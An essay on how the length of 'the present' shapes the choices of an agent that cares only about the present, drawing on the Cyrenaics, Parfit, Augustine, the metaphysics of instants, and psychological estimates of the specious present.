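# How Long the Present Lasts for an Agent Who Cares Only About the Present

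## Concern that stops at the present, and why its length matters

Some theories of rational choice describe an agent who cares only about what happens now. Philosophers disagree about whether such an agent could be rational. The description is also incomplete, because "now" has no agreed length. Given the same options, an agent whose present lasts a second will choose differently from one whose present lasts a day, so nobody can predict the agent's choices without specifying the length.

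### Aristippus and the Cyrenaics

The standard ancient example of concern only for the present is Aristippus of Cyrene (about 435 to 350 BC), a pupil of Socrates with whom the Cyrenaic school of hedonists began. O'Keefe (2002) observes in *The Cyrenaics on Pleasure, Happiness, and Future-Concern* that almost all other ancient ethicists made happiness over a whole life the highest good. The Cyrenaics instead held that the highest good was the particular pleasure, and they treated happiness as a mere sum of such pleasures. According to the biographer Diogenes Laertius, Aristippus enjoyed what was present and did not toil for what was not.

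Athenaeus, writing in the Roman period, reports in *The Deipnosophists* that Aristippus judged the good by the present alone, but the report doesn't establish how long the present lasts. It uses the adjective *monochronos*, roughly "single-timed", which translators interpret differently. Yonge (1854) translates it as "short-lived" and applies it to happiness. In the version O'Keefe prints, the experience of pleasure is "for a single time only". Roochnik (2024), in *The Pleasure of Presence*, has pleasure occupying "one temporal unit". That phrase sounds measurable, but the Greek adjective doesn't specify the unit's length, and on Yonge's reading there is no unit.

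Aelian's report, which Laudator Temporis Acti's *Live for the Moment* (2019) prints in Greek and English, looks more definite. Aristippus told people to fix their minds on the day, and then on the part of the day in which each of them is acting or thinking. It is tempting to count two lengths here, but the sentence narrows from one to the other: the day is a step on the way to the smaller span. And the smaller span has no constant size, since it lasts as long as the act or the thought does. The Annicereans, a later branch of the school, also tied the matter to action. They recognised no end for life as a whole, only a special end for each action, namely the pleasure resulting from it. (That pleasure may of course arrive after the action is over, so even this does not quite tell us where concern stops.)

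None of this is strong evidence for what Aristippus himself thought. Athenaeus and Aelian wrote some five centuries after his death, and O'Keefe warns that in such late sources "Aristippus" is mostly a stand-in for the school or a figure of abuse. Aelian's sentence is also advice about worry, which a person could follow while still believing that next year's pleasures count. Cicero reports that the Cyrenaics advised people to anticipate future harms to suffer less when they came, which is hard to reconcile with total indifference to the future. O'Reilly defends that report as reliable in *Cicero Reading the Cyrenaics on the Anticipation of Future Harms*.

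O'Keefe offers two reconstructions of the Cyrenaic school. On the "conservative" one, future pleasures do have value once they arrive, but planning for them is self-defeating, so the best policy is to enjoy what is at hand. On the "radical" one, which O'Keefe prefers, what is good for a person depends on what that person desires at the moment, and people happen to desire near pleasures much more than distant ones. Neither reconstruction includes the principle that later pleasures count for nothing. O'Keefe also points out that even reaching for a glass of water involves concern for a state of affairs a few seconds away. A Cyrenaic's present must therefore cover at least the "specious present", William James's term, taken from E. R. Clay, for the short span that seems to be present all at once.

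### Sidgwick's question to the egoist

The modern form of the position began as a challenge to egoism in Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick imagined an egoist who asks the utilitarian why he should give up his own happiness for the greater happiness of another person. If that question is fair, Sidgwick argued, one may equally ask the egoist why he should "sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future". Hume's view of the self makes this second question harder to dismiss. If the permanent "I" is a fiction and a person is only a connected series of feelings, why should one part of the series care about another part any more than about someone else's series?

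Sidgwick did not press the point. He thought that whether a moment comes earlier or later is not in itself a reason to care more about it. Parfit (1984) did press it in *Reasons and Persons*, as an objection to prudence, or what he calls the self-interest theory. According to prudence, each person should give equal weight to every part of his own life and may give that life more weight than other people's. Prudence is therefore a hybrid, neutral about times but partial about persons. Utilitarianism is neutral about both, while a theory on which reasons belong to the agent at the time of acting is partial about both. Defenders of either purer theory can attack prudence with an argument that defenders of prudence use against the other.

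The objection relies on an analogy between "I" and "now". A person deciding how to act asks "What shall I do now?", and both words pick something out from the speaker's own position. Parfit argues that if a reason can have force for me without having force for you, it can also have force for me now without having force for me later. The prudent person must deny this, but arguments for denying it tend to prove more than the prudent person wants, since they may also show that reasons must be neutral between people.

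In *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, Brink (2010) defends the hybrid by appeal to compensation. If I go to the dentist today for the sake of my teeth in ten years, I later benefit from what I went through, whereas I get nothing back if I suffer for the sake of your teeth. A critic can answer that me-now gets nothing back from me-later either, but Brink doubts that "me-now" names any definite subject of compensation.

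Whoever wins that exchange, the likeness between "I" and "now" does not determine how long the present lasts. Parfit says the likeness is only formal, since particular times do not resemble particular people. A person's birth and death give the reach of "I" something like natural limits, but the word "now" does not settle whether the time it picks out lasts a second or an afternoon. Sidgwick's phrasing leaves the same gap, because a "part" of a series of feelings can be any size. If the parity argument succeeds, it shows that an agent may favour the present, but not how much time that includes.

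### Four positions that sound alike

An agent with present-only concern gives weight to what happens within the present stage (the stretch of the agent's existence that counts as "now") and none to what happens after it. Parfit calls a self-interested version of this "Egoism of the Present". In its hedonistic form, each person has most reason to do whatever will most improve his present state of mind.

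The present-aim theory, which Parfit takes much more seriously, says in its simplest version that each of us has most reason to do what would best fulfil our present desires, including those about the future. A woman who now wants her grandchildren to go to university has a reason, on this theory, to put money today into a fund that pays out in twenty years. Parfit places the two views at opposite extremes. Under the simple present-aim theory, any act could be rational given suitable desires, while the hedonistic Egoism of the Present always demands one kind of act. But if a person's interests simply consist in the fulfilment of desires, including desires about remote things, then serving the interests of "me-now" may amount to fulfilling my present desires, and the two views may coincide. Present-only concern therefore has to be defined by when outcomes happen, not by when the agent wants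 them.

A different idea is that rationality should be judged moment by moment. Hedden defends this in *Time-Slice Rationality* with two theses. Synchronicity holds that the attitudes you ought to have at a time do not directly depend on the attitudes you have at other times. Impartiality holds that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Hedden's example is a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without any new evidence. For Hedden, the physicist's fault is the same as that of several physicists who hold conflicting beliefs on the same evidence, and has nothing to do with disloyalty to an earlier self. These theses concern how to assess an agent's rationality, and leave open what the agent cares about. As a reviewer of Hedden's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews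 notes, a person's present desires about the future count, but not the desires the person will actually have later. So a time-slice (an agent as it is at one moment) can care strongly about saving for retirement.

The last thesis, presentism, is about time itself and holds that only present things exist. Brink distinguishes it from normative presentism, a rival to prudence which holds that only an agent's present interests give it reasons. Aristippus seems to conflate the two. According to Athenaeus, he ignored past enjoyment because it no longer exists, and future enjoyment because it does not yet exist and is uncertain. But someone who thinks only the present is real can still book a dentist for tomorrow's toothache, which will exist when it comes. Uncertainty justifies giving a doubtful pleasure less weight in proportion to the doubt, which Sidgwick and Brink both accept as part of prudence,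 but it gives no reason to ignore a future pleasure that is sure to arrive.

### A weight that drops to zero

A simple formula makes the role of length visible. Let *t* be the delay between a choice and an outcome, and let *d* be the length of the present, measured from the moment of choice. An agent with present-only concern multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight *w*(*t*), where

*w*(*t*) = 1 if 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *d*, and *w*(*t*) = 0 if *t* > *d*.

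The agent then picks the option with the largest weighted total. Suppose it can have 1 unit of pleasure immediately or 10 units later, and the later pleasure is certain.

| Length of the present (*d*) | 10 units after two seconds | 10 units after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One second | Takes 1 now (1 against 0) | Takes 1 now (1 against 0) |
| Five seconds | Waits (10 against 1) | Takes 1 now (1 against 0) |
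| One hour | Waits (10 against 1) | Waits (10 against 1) |

Raising the later reward to ten million units would not change any cell, because the reward is still multiplied by zero. With ordinary impatience, by contrast, a large enough reward can make up for the wait. Inside the boundary, the agent is not impatient at all. If its present lasts one hour, it is indifferent between a pleasure now and the same pleasure in fifty-nine minutes, and it will accept a smaller pain in the first minute to avoid a larger one in the fiftieth. It behaves like Sidgwick's prudent person with a very short life, and one could again ask Sidgwick's question of why it should make sacrifices in the first minute for the sake of the fiftieth.

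The formula also changes how to read Parfit's best-known case against the Egoism of the Present. I am in agony that will end for ever if I endure it for one more minute. If I press a button, it stops at once but returns within a few minutes and then lasts fifty years. Parfit says that on the hedonistic version of the theory I should press, and he calls the view absurd. Suppose the agony returns after three minutes. For an agent whose present lasts one second, pressing removes all the agony that counts. For an agent whose present lasts an hour, pressing brings fifty-seven minutes of agony that count and not pressing brings one, so this agent does not press. The verdict switches when *d* is four minutes, because the *d* − 3 minutes of agony that pressing brings then equal the one minute it saves.

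But a longer present does not make the theory sensible. If the agony stays away for a full hour before its fifty years begin, the agent with a one-hour present presses too. In general, the agent's choice switches when its present extends one minute past the agony's return. The length of the present therefore determines which disasters the agent will choose, but for any finite *d*, some respite is long enough to tempt it into one.

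### Moving and fixed boundaries

So far *d* has described a single choice. Agents choose repeatedly, and the end of the present can behave in two ways as time passes. A moving boundary advances with the agent and always lies *d* ahead. A fixed boundary stays at one date, so the length of the present, measured from the moment of choice, shrinks as that date approaches. The day, in Aelian's report, would most naturally give a fixed boundary, with sixteen hours left at eight in the morning and ten minutes left at ten minutes to midnight.

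Suppose an offer, open all afternoon, to give up 1 unit of pleasure immediately in return for 10 units at two o'clock. An agent whose present always extends one hour ahead declines at noon, because its present ends at one. At a quarter past one, its present extends to a quarter past two, so it accepts. Even at noon it may know that it will soon want the later pleasure, but that knowledge gives it no reason to accept yet. An agent whose present ends at midnight accepts at noon and would also accept an hour later. But late in the evening, it will give up nothing for a benefit fifteen minutes away if midnight falls in between, even though it will care about the whole next day once midnight passes.

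The difference affects whether present-only concern can stay as narrow as it looks. With a moving boundary, the agent's present at noon and its present at half past twelve share half an hour, so concern may pass from each stage to the next through the overlap. Successive days don't overlap, so an argument that works for one kind of boundary may not apply to the other.

What the boundary is, whether anything justifies it, and whether it is sharp are separate questions. Someone might discover from an agent's choices that its present lasts five seconds without having any reason to think five seconds a better length than six. Midnight is a sharp boundary, but it is hard to see why a pain at one minute to twelve should matter when the same pain two minutes later does not. The time it takes to drink a glass of water is easier to justify, since the act and the relief of thirst belong together, but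 nobody could name the exact instant the drinking ends. The formula above is perfectly sharp, since an outcome at *d* counts in full and an outcome a millionth of a second later counts for nothing. This conflicts with the plausible thought that so tiny a difference in delay cannot decide whether an outcome matters.

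## The present as an instant or as the smallest interval of time

Whatever length someone proposes for the present, one can ask why it should not be a little longer or shorter. One way to avoid this question is to say that the present has no length. Augustine argued in *Confessions*, written around AD 400, that the present does in fact have no length.

His question was what we mean by a long time. The past no longer exists and the future does not exist yet, so if any time is long, it has to be the present. Can a hundred years be present? In the first year of a century the other ninety-nine are still to come, and in any middle year some have gone and others have not arrived, so at most one year is present. But the same goes for the year and its months, for the day and its hours, and for the hour, which "passes away in fleeting fractions". Augustine concludes that only something indivisible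 deserves the name of present, and that it has no length, because anything with length divides into past and future. (Aelian's Aristippus made the first of these cuts when he narrowed the day to the part in which one is acting. He stopped there.)

Each time Augustine cuts the present shorter, he relies on the principle that a stretch of time with an earlier and a later part is never present as a whole. This shows only that the present has no earlier and later parts. To conclude that it has no length, he must also assume that every length of time can be divided. If time comes in smallest units, a single unit would also satisfy the principle, despite having a tiny length. So on his reasoning, the present could be either an instant or the smallest interval of time.

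The case that nobody has to choose the present's length is stronger if the present is an instant than if it is the smallest interval of time. An instant lasts zero seconds, and unlike five seconds, zero has no shorter alternative. Zero is also the same length in every unit, since zero seconds is zero hours. And nobody has to decide where an instant ends, because it ends where it begins.

Even some who believe that only the present exists deny that it shrinks to an instant. *The Present*, an essay defending that belief, treats the vanishing present as an illusion that arises when we try to introspect on the present apart from the things we perceive. It holds that a photograph on a shelf belongs to the present for as long as it exists and one can look back at it. This makes the present longer than an instant but gives it no single usable length, since the photograph may last fifty years and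 a soap bubble two seconds.

### Why every option ties

Setting *d* = 0 in the formula for present-only concern makes the weight *w*(*t*) equal to 1 at *t* = 0 and to 0 at every later time. Write *v*ₐ(*t*) for the value that exists at delay *t* if the agent takes option *a*. The weighted total for *a* is then simply

*V*(*a*) = *v*ₐ(0).

If all of an option's effects come after the choice, *v*ₐ(0) is the same for every option, because it depends only on how things already are. So *V*(*a*) = *V*(*b*) for any two options. A man with his hand on a hot stove is in pain at this instant whether or not he is about to pull the hand away, so present-only concern gives him no reason to move it or to leave it there. In Parfit's case of the agony and the button, an agent whose present lasts a second presses the button. If *d* = 0, the agent is indifferent, because the relief comes after the press, even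 if only slightly.

If pleasure accumulates over time, the pleasure within the present is the area under the curve of intensity between 0 and *d*. When the present is an instant, *d* is 0, so this area is zero whatever the agent does. Comparing intensities at that instant instead doesn't help, because the choice comes too late to change the intensity at *t* = 0.

The options can also tie when *d* is greater than zero. Let *λ* be the shortest delay after which any two of the agent's options differ in something it values. By the same reasoning, *V*(*a*) = *V*(*b*) for every *d* smaller than *λ*. The fastest nerve signals in a human arm travel at roughly a hundred metres per second, so a command needs about a hundredth of a second to reach the hand, and any relief takes longer. If the man at the stove can only move his hand or leave it there, he is as indifferent when the present lasts a thousandth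 of a second as when it is an instant.

Builes and Impagnatiello, in *Experience and Time*, cite philosophers who reject the assumption that effects come later than their causes and argue that the two are always simultaneous. If they are right, the present instant could include some of an action's effects. But pulling a hand off a stove would still take time, and the relief would come only at the end.

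### Value in the act itself

A more promising exception is value that lies in the act itself rather than in its effects. If some acts are good in themselves at the instant of acting, *v*ₐ(0) can differ between options, which would break the tie.

Bodily acts are hard to fit into an instant. Aristotle held that things move or rest only during an interval, a view Loke uses in *On Finitism and the Beginning of the Universe* to illustrate how stretches of time might join. If Aristotle is right, nobody raises an arm at an instant. Someone who thinks a moving body has a velocity at each instant can reply that the arm is moving at *t* = 0. Even so, whether the movement is a wave to a friend or a swat at a fly depends largely on what comes before and after it.

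A state of will is a better candidate, since perhaps a person can be resolved, at an instant, to tell the truth, and perhaps being so resolved is good in itself. But the agent has to compare the options before settling on one, and the resolve is still in the future during the comparison. Augustine observes that when we think over an action in advance, the thinking is present and the action is still future. The good of being resolved therefore falls outside the present at every instant of deliberation, and the agent gives it no weight. An onlooker could use that good to evaluate the choice at the instant it occurs, but the agent could not use it to arrive at the choice.

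Augustine places the future within the present, as expectation in the soul. This suggests another reply: the man at the stove might count the expectation of relief he has when he decides to pull his hand away. If the decision and the expectation occur at the same instant, his options no longer tie. But they differ only in what he expects, so a confident false belief that relief is coming counts as much as a true one. If he could make himself believe that the stove was about to cool, he would have no reason to prefer moving his hand.

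### Whether an instant can hold an experience

For a hedonist, only pleasure felt at an instant could make that instant good, and many philosophers doubt that pleasure can be felt at an instant. Builes and Impagnatiello, who eventually reject this doubt, formulate it as a thesis they call Minimal Positive Duration: there is some positive length *L* such that, whenever a basic experience makes you conscious at a time, that experience fills an interval at least *L* long which includes that time. An experience is *basic* if you do not have it by having other experiences. Hearing a whole song is not basic, since you hear it by hearing its chords.

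They give three reasons for believing that experiences take time. First, we seem to perceive change directly. Seeing a ball move is different from seeing it in one place while remembering it in another, and it is hard to understand how an experience without duration could have movement in it. Second, a pain without duration is hard to conceive. We can imagine a very short pain, but hardly a person who exists for a single instant and spends it in agony. Third, experience depends on brain processes that take time, such as the firing of neurons. If an experience occupies the same interval as the process that underlies it, the experience takes time too.

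*Sub-experiences and Minimal Duration* (2018), a blog post, gives an example in which no experience lasts less than 100 milliseconds. The figure is illustrative, since estimates of the span of experience vary a good deal. Someone enjoys a second of pleasure, divided into twenty periods of 50 milliseconds. The post tentatively holds that the person feels pleasure during the first period, yet if the person had been knocked unconscious as that period ended, there would have been no pleasure at all. So if experiences do have a minimum duration, an agent whose present is only the first 50 milliseconds cannot have the pleasure it cares about unless that pleasure continues through the next 50, which lie outside its present.

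Builes and Impagnatiello find this sort of dependence on the future incredible, and they argue against it with a thought experiment called Two Rooms. You are in a closed room, looking at a red wall, and a perfect duplicate of you is doing the same in an exactly similar room. Directly after noon, a bomb destroys the duplicate's room, and nothing happens to yours. The duplicate seems to be conscious at noon, since the two rooms do not differ up to and including noon. Now suppose that a quantum event determines whether the bomb goes off, with a fifty per cent chance of each outcome. If the duplicate has to survive past noon in order to be conscious at noon, then at noon there is only a fifty per cent chance that the duplicate is *already* conscious.

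From this case they draw a principle. If you are conscious at *t*, at least one experience that makes you so does not run past *t*. Other experiences may overlap *t* and continue beyond it, but they cannot be the only ones responsible. The trouble comes from combining this principle with Minimal Positive Duration:

1. You are conscious at *t*.
2. So some experience that makes you conscious at *t* runs no later than *t*.
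3. That experience is at least *L* long.
4. So you were conscious throughout the interval from *t* − *L* to *t*.

The move from the first line to the last is what they call the inductive premise, and it applies again at *t* − *L*, *t* − 2*L*, and so on to *t* − *NL* for every whole number *N*. With *L* at 100 milliseconds, ten steps go back a second and about 25 billion steps go back eighty years. Nothing stops the series at conception or at the Big Bang, so anyone who is conscious now has been conscious for an infinite time.

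This argument resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time seems never to destroy a heap of sand, but Builes and Impagnatiello deny that the two are the same. They doubt that consciousness has borderline cases. Even if it does, *L* need not be the exact minimum, since any length safely below it will do, such as half the Planck time, a unit of about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. The inductive premise also follows from two theses that people hold for other reasons, whereas the step in the heap paradox rests only on the thought that one grain makes no difference.

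One of the two theses must be false. Builes and Impagnatiello reject Minimal Positive Duration. They hold that basic experiences occur at instants, and that your physical state at an instant alone determines which ones you have then. They must then answer each of the three reasons for it. On change, they note that an experience without duration might still *represent* something that has duration, as many theorists believe.

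Their answer about momentary pain is harder to accept. They imagine a physical duplicate of a suffering person that exists for only an instant, and another that stays frozen in a single state forever, apparently in eternal pain. Both cases seem absurd, yet their view seems to allow them. They reply that neither duplicate is possible, because the physical states behind pain have causal powers that force certain consequences to follow. This reply assumes a lot of metaphysics, though they argue that anyone who ties experience to a person's intrinsic physical state needs it anyway.

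They concede that the slowness of brain processes is perhaps the strongest objection. They reply that the science of consciousness depends on what people can notice and report, which is coarse-grained in time, so its results cannot rule out experiences on a finer scale. That seems correct, but the results aren't evidence for such experiences either.

Those who want to keep Minimal Positive Duration can instead reject the principle drawn from Two Rooms. Builes and Impagnatiello recommend that they regard consciousness as a vague, high-level process, like digestion. Whether a stomach is digesting at exactly noon plausibly depends on what happens for some time around noon, and hardly anyone would find that incredible. If consciousness is similar, the series of steps into the past never starts. The dispute therefore depends on what consciousness is, and the argument from Two Rooms will persuade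 mainly those who already think consciousness is fundamental and precise.

Whether a pain can exist at an instant matters less for present-only concern than one might expect. If Builes and Impagnatiello are right that it can, *v*ₐ(0) can be very bad, but it is equally bad under every option.

### The smallest interval

Philosophers who hold that time really passes disagree about how long the present is. William Lane Craig's *Extent of the present* (2000) compares three conceptions of the present: instantaneous, atomic (an indivisible interval), and non-metrical, meaning that it has no length until one specifies what it is the present *of*.

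Craig (2022) argues in *This Instant!* that if the present were an instant, it could never give way to another. Between any two instants there is always a third, so no instant comes next, yet the passage of time seems to require one present to follow another. Alcock reconstructs this argument in detail in *A Defence of Non-Extensive Presentism* and thinks it weak, because the result is strange, as infinite collections often are, but not contradictory.

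If the present is the smallest interval of time, each present has an immediate successor. Alcock reports two estimates of the interval's length. Dividing the diameter of an elementary particle by the speed of light gives about 10⁻²³ seconds, and using the Planck length instead gives about 10⁻⁴³ seconds. On this conception, change is jerky. Suppose the smallest interval were one second and a particle were passing a stationary one at a metre per second. If the moving particle were half a metre short of the other at one time, it would be half a metre beyond it at the next, and the two would never be level. Alcock regards this too as merely weird.

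The smallest interval of time looks like a second boundary for the present that nobody has to choose. Alcock argues that if the present were longer than this minimum, say five times as long, something would have to explain why it was five times, and it is hard to imagine future physics doing so. But Alcock also asks why the present could not have been longer than the minimum. Presents of 10⁻²⁰ seconds and 10⁻⁵ seconds both seem possible, and Alcock finds no principled place to stop before two thousand years, in which case the Second Temple in Jerusalem would still be present.

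Any present with a finite length faces a further objection, because such an interval has a beginning and an end. If both boundary points belong to the present, one is earlier than the other, so one must be past or future as well as present, which is impossible. If neither belongs to it, some points exist without being present, so not everything is present. Calling the interval indivisible doesn't obviously help, because a finite length still seems to need a beginning and an end. Alcock concludes that people who believe that only the present exists should stop believing in times and durations altogether.

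If the present is the smallest interval of time, an agent who cares only about the present has no basis for choosing between options. In that interval, 10⁻²³ seconds, light travels about the width of a proton, so no signal could get from a decision to anything the agent might feel. Because the interval is far shorter than *λ*, all options tie, just as they do if the present is an instant.

Craig favours the non-metrical conception. In a passage Loke quotes from Craig's book on time, Craig says there is no such thing as "the present" on its own. It is always the present thing or event, and it lasts as long as that thing or event does. Alcock finds the passage ambiguous. It may mean that the phrase "the present" is incomplete, that the concept of the present includes no length, or that length does not apply to presentness at all.

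The last of these readings gives no value of *d* for the formula. If the phrase is incomplete, so is the description of an agent who cares only about the present, since the agent may have in mind the present hour, the present illness or the present war. Tomorrow's pain counts if the noun is "illness" but not if it is "hour". Craig accepts that what is present varies with context, which is harmless for his purposes. But it matters to someone deciding whether to take an unpleasant medicine tonight, because the answer depends on the noun and Craig does not say which one to use.

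### From what exists to what matters

Even if metaphysics shows that only the present exists and that the present is an instant, it does not follow that only an instant is worth caring about. Tomorrow's toothache would still be worth a dentist's appointment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presentism* (2018) adds a contrast with the past. Last year's headache and tomorrow's are equally non-existent, yet we worry about tomorrow's in a way that we don't about last year's.

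Even if the future is real, that would not refute present-only concern either. An agent can believe that past, present and future are equally real and still care only about what happens now, just as a selfish person can believe that other people exist.

Alcock's boundary-point objection has no force against the length of time an agent cares about, because it depends on something being both present and not present. An agent whose present stage lasts five seconds can give weight to the fifth second without believing that it has already arrived, and can count both ends of the interval without contradiction. Augustine's principle has no force here either. An hour is never present as a whole, which may be a reason to deny that all of it exists at once, but is not a reason against caring about all of it.

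Alcock's demand for an explanation does carry over, because it is as fair to ask "why five and not six?" about concern as about reality. Facts about what fits into a stretch of time also carry over. If basic experiences last at least *L*, a present shorter than *L* contains no complete experience, and Brink objects that a momentary slice of a person does not last long enough to be compensated for a sacrifice. A present shorter than *λ* contains no valued difference between the agent's options. The man at the stove has a reason to move his hand only if his present lasts at least until the pain begins to ease.

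## The span of immediate experience

The man at the stove needs a present long enough to include some relief. The specious present, the short span that seems present all at once, might be long enough, and nobody would have to choose its length because it depends on how human perception works. Psychologists have been trying to measure this span since the nineteenth century.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James quotes E. R. Clay's explanation of the term "specious present". To a listener, all the notes in a bar of a song seem to belong to the present, and so do all the positions of a meteor to someone watching it cross the sky. But by the time the last note sounds, the others are over. Clay concluded that what we experience as present is "really a part of the past", which is why he called it specious. James, however, thought that the durationless present is an abstraction nobody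 experiences, and that the present we live in is "no knife-edge, but a saddle-back". We feel a short duration as a whole, with an earlier and a later end, and only afterwards divide it into parts.

James believed in such a span because having one feeling after another is not enough to make a person aware of the succession. If one note merely gives way to the next, neither experience includes the fact that one followed the other. To hear that, a person must somehow have both notes in mind together.

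### Whether experience itself has a length

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) divides accounts of how we experience change into three models. For example, someone might hear two notes, *do* and then *re*, half a second apart.

On the cinematic model, a stream of consciousness is a rapid succession of static snapshots. Each experience and its contents are instantaneous or very brief. The philosopher Barry Dainton objects with a story about five people standing beside a tennis court with their eyes shut. One after another, each opens their eyes for a moment. Together they get a succession of glimpses of the game, but nobody sees the ball move. Philippe Chuard, who defends the model, replies that we never perceive change directly and only seem to, partly because we remember earlier snapshots and miss the small gaps between them.

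On the retentional model, the experience is still momentary but its content covers an interval. While *re* sounds, the hearer's experience also includes a representation of *do* as just past, which Husserl called a retention. An experience that takes hardly any time can therefore have content that covers half a second.

On the extensional model, the experience itself takes time. Hearing *do* and *re* as a succession takes half a second because the notes do, and hearing *do* is an earlier part of the same experience. Arstila (2023), in *Explanation in theories of the specious present*, describes the disagreement with retentionalists as one about whether the content of an experience has the same duration as its vehicle, the state that underlies the experience. Extensionalists think it does, and retentionalists think it doesn't. Arstila doubts that either side has explained how we experience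 change. Perhaps *do* unconsciously alters how *re* sounds, so that a hearer can experience succession without having both notes in one experience.

Integrated information theory (IIT), which identifies an experience with a structure of causes and effects within a physical system, also separates felt length from clock time. According to *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), the experienced present is a structure specified by the system's current state, not a process that unfolds over clock time. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) adds that a moment feels as if it lasts because it includes other moments, and would feel like an instant if it included none. If so, an experience may feel long even if it takes little clock time.

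### A span that lies mostly in the past

Clay's observation is a problem for anyone who wants to limit concern to the specious present. James placed the core of the specious present in "the dozen seconds or less that have just elapsed", and nobody can change those seconds. If an agent gave weight only to them when choosing, all options would rank equally, as they do when the present is an instant.

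The span can still set the length of the present, *d*, if the agent counts whatever it will experience *together with* the moment of choice. Suppose the span lasts one second. A sensation half a second after the choice will belong to an experience that also includes the choice, but a sensation two seconds after it will not. So *d* is the length of the span, measured forward from the moment of choice.

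This repair suits the extensional model, on which the experience under way at the moment of choice may continue for most of a second. On the retentional model, that experience is over at once. A later experience may retain the choice as just past, but it is a new experience that represents an old one, much as a memory does. So unless the agent has a reason to care about later experiences that retain this one, *d* falls back to zero. On the cinematic model, *d* cannot exceed the length of one snapshot. A letter in Inference discusses a proposal by Michael Herzog and colleagues that perception comes in discrete frames, and suggests that a frame lasts about 370 milliseconds, which would mean two or three frames of conscious perception a second.

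The models also differ on whether the boundary moves continuously or in jumps. James compared the specious present to a rainbow on a waterfall, which stays in place while the water runs through it. On this view, the boundary moves with the agent, always one span ahead. The psychologist Ernst Pöppel has proposed instead that conscious activity comes in separate windows of about three seconds. The boundary would then stay fixed until the current window closed, and whether a pain due in one second counted would depend on when that window had opened. White (2017), in *The three-second "subjective present"*, finds such windows implausible because two events a few milliseconds apart would not be combined if one window ended between them. The whole content would also vanish every three seconds, although people keep track of an utterance for much longer.

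### What the estimates measure

The length of a specious present can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* distinguishes the duration of an event, the duration of the stimulus it produces in the sense organs, how long the resulting experience lasts by the clock, and how long it feels. A flash that lasts a thousandth of a second can produce a visual experience of 100 to 400 milliseconds, and a minute spent waiting for a pan to boil feels longer than a minute. The entry also gives figures from the psychologists Paul Fraisse and Vittorio Benussi and the philosophers Dainton, Michael Lockwood and Galen Strawson.

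Kent and Wittmann (2021), in *Time consciousness*, distinguish "functional moments", which are brief, nonconscious building blocks of perception, from a longer "experienced moment" in which a person is aware of events following one another. White (2020), in *The perceived present*, treats the present as a store of perceptual information in which every item is marked as happening now.

| Estimate | Length | What it measures |
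|---|---|---|
| James, from Wundt's experiments | 3.6 to 6 seconds | Twelve rhythmic sounds that listeners could grasp as one group |
| James, from Dietze's experiments | Up to 12 seconds | Forty sounds that listeners could remember as a whole |
| Fraisse | Up to 5 seconds | Durations that people perceive without relying on memory |
| Pöppel's three-second hypothesis | 2 to 3 seconds | A window within which the brain automatically combines events |
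| Kent and Wittmann | About 300 milliseconds to 3 seconds | The experience of change and succession |
| Lockwood | 1 to 1.5 seconds | Change that a person experiences directly |
| Benussi | 750 milliseconds | The longest change that people apprehend as a unit |
| Dainton | Half a second or less | Change that a person experiences directly |
| Strawson | About 300 milliseconds | The lived present of experience |
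| IIT | A hundred milliseconds or so | One discrete experience |
| White (2020) | At most about 100 milliseconds | How long an item keeps its "present" marker |

The longest figure is 120 times the shortest, but the figures don't all measure the same thing. James's figures show how many sounds a person can hold in mind as a group without counting, which depends on memory as much as on perception. He also thought the span had a vague fringe and might stretch to a minute. The encyclopedia offers a simple test, in which you clap three times, one second apart, and ask yourself at the third clap whether you are still directly aware of the first. If you are not, your immediate experience spans less than two seconds.

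White's hundred milliseconds is the longest that a perceptual result keeps its marker, so it isn't the length of a stretch of events either. Detecting faint movement against visual noise can take three seconds, but the same limit applies once the result emerges. In *The perceptual timescape* (2024), White adds another store, lasting about a second, which records how long ago things happened and so gives the perceived present a history. In both papers White avoids saying which of this information is conscious.

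### The three-second hypothesis

Pöppel's figure is still in use. *Becoming, Duration, and the Evolving Block Universe* (2026), a paper on the nature of time, relies on a window of two to three seconds. White's 2017 review examined eight lines of research that bear on the hypothesis, including seven that its supporters had cited.

In studies of duration, people hear or see something and then try to reproduce how long it lasted. Some results suggest a break at around two to three seconds. Woodrow found in 1930 that the variability of people's attempts stayed at 8 to 10 per cent for durations up to two seconds and jumped to 16 or 17 per cent for longer ones, where participants felt they were guessing. If the brain handles short durations automatically, a distracting second task should disturb only the longer ones, but in three studies it disturbed durations on both sides of the supposed break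 to a similar extent. Pöppel also cites as evidence the "indifference point", the duration that people reproduce as neither too long nor too short. It is about three seconds when experimenters use durations from one second to five, but that is also the midpoint of the range. Pöppel accepts that the indifference point is partly an artefact of the experiment but maintains that it also reflects a basic neuronal process.

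Tapping in time with a metronome is also weaker evidence for a fixed window than it first seemed. When the beats are close together, people tap slightly early, so they must be predicting the beat. Once the gap exceeds about 1.8 seconds, their timing becomes more erratic and some taps come late, as reactions to the beat. When Repp and Doggett told people to keep predicting, the change disappeared, which suggests that people switch because reacting is easier. In a related task, listeners try to hear an even series of beats as a rhythm. They mostly fail when the beats are more than about 1.5 seconds apart. The groups they form last 2.9 seconds at one beat per second but only one second at five, whereas a fixed window would have produced groups of the same length at every speed.

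Films of people chopping, peeling and wiping in several cultures show that such actions most often last two or three seconds, though some last nine or more. White objects that these results depend on what researchers count as one action. A study of chewing that treated a pause of 1.5 seconds as the end of a burst found that bursts averaged 2.9 seconds. Another study, which required a pause of two seconds, found an average of 13 seconds. Speech provides better support. Roll and colleagues found signs in brain recordings that people insert a phrase boundary about every 2.7 seconds, however fast the clauses arrive. White attributes this to the fading of short-term memory for words. White also cites research that the hypothesis's supporters had not considered, in which viewers divide filmed activity into the smallest units that seem natural. The average length of these units ranged from 3.5 to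 19 seconds.

The three remaining lines of evidence concern perception and attention. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to face one way and then the other, reverses every 4.4 to 7.5 seconds on average, and flashing it on and off can stretch the interval to about 20 seconds. After something draws a person's attention to a place, the person is slower to notice the next thing there for about three seconds. With several stimuli the effect lasts six seconds, and one comparison found the effect only when people were searching for something. The brain also responds distinctively to an odd sound in a repetitive series. In one study this response was strongest when the sounds came three seconds apart, but it still occurred at nine seconds and, in some participants, at twelve.

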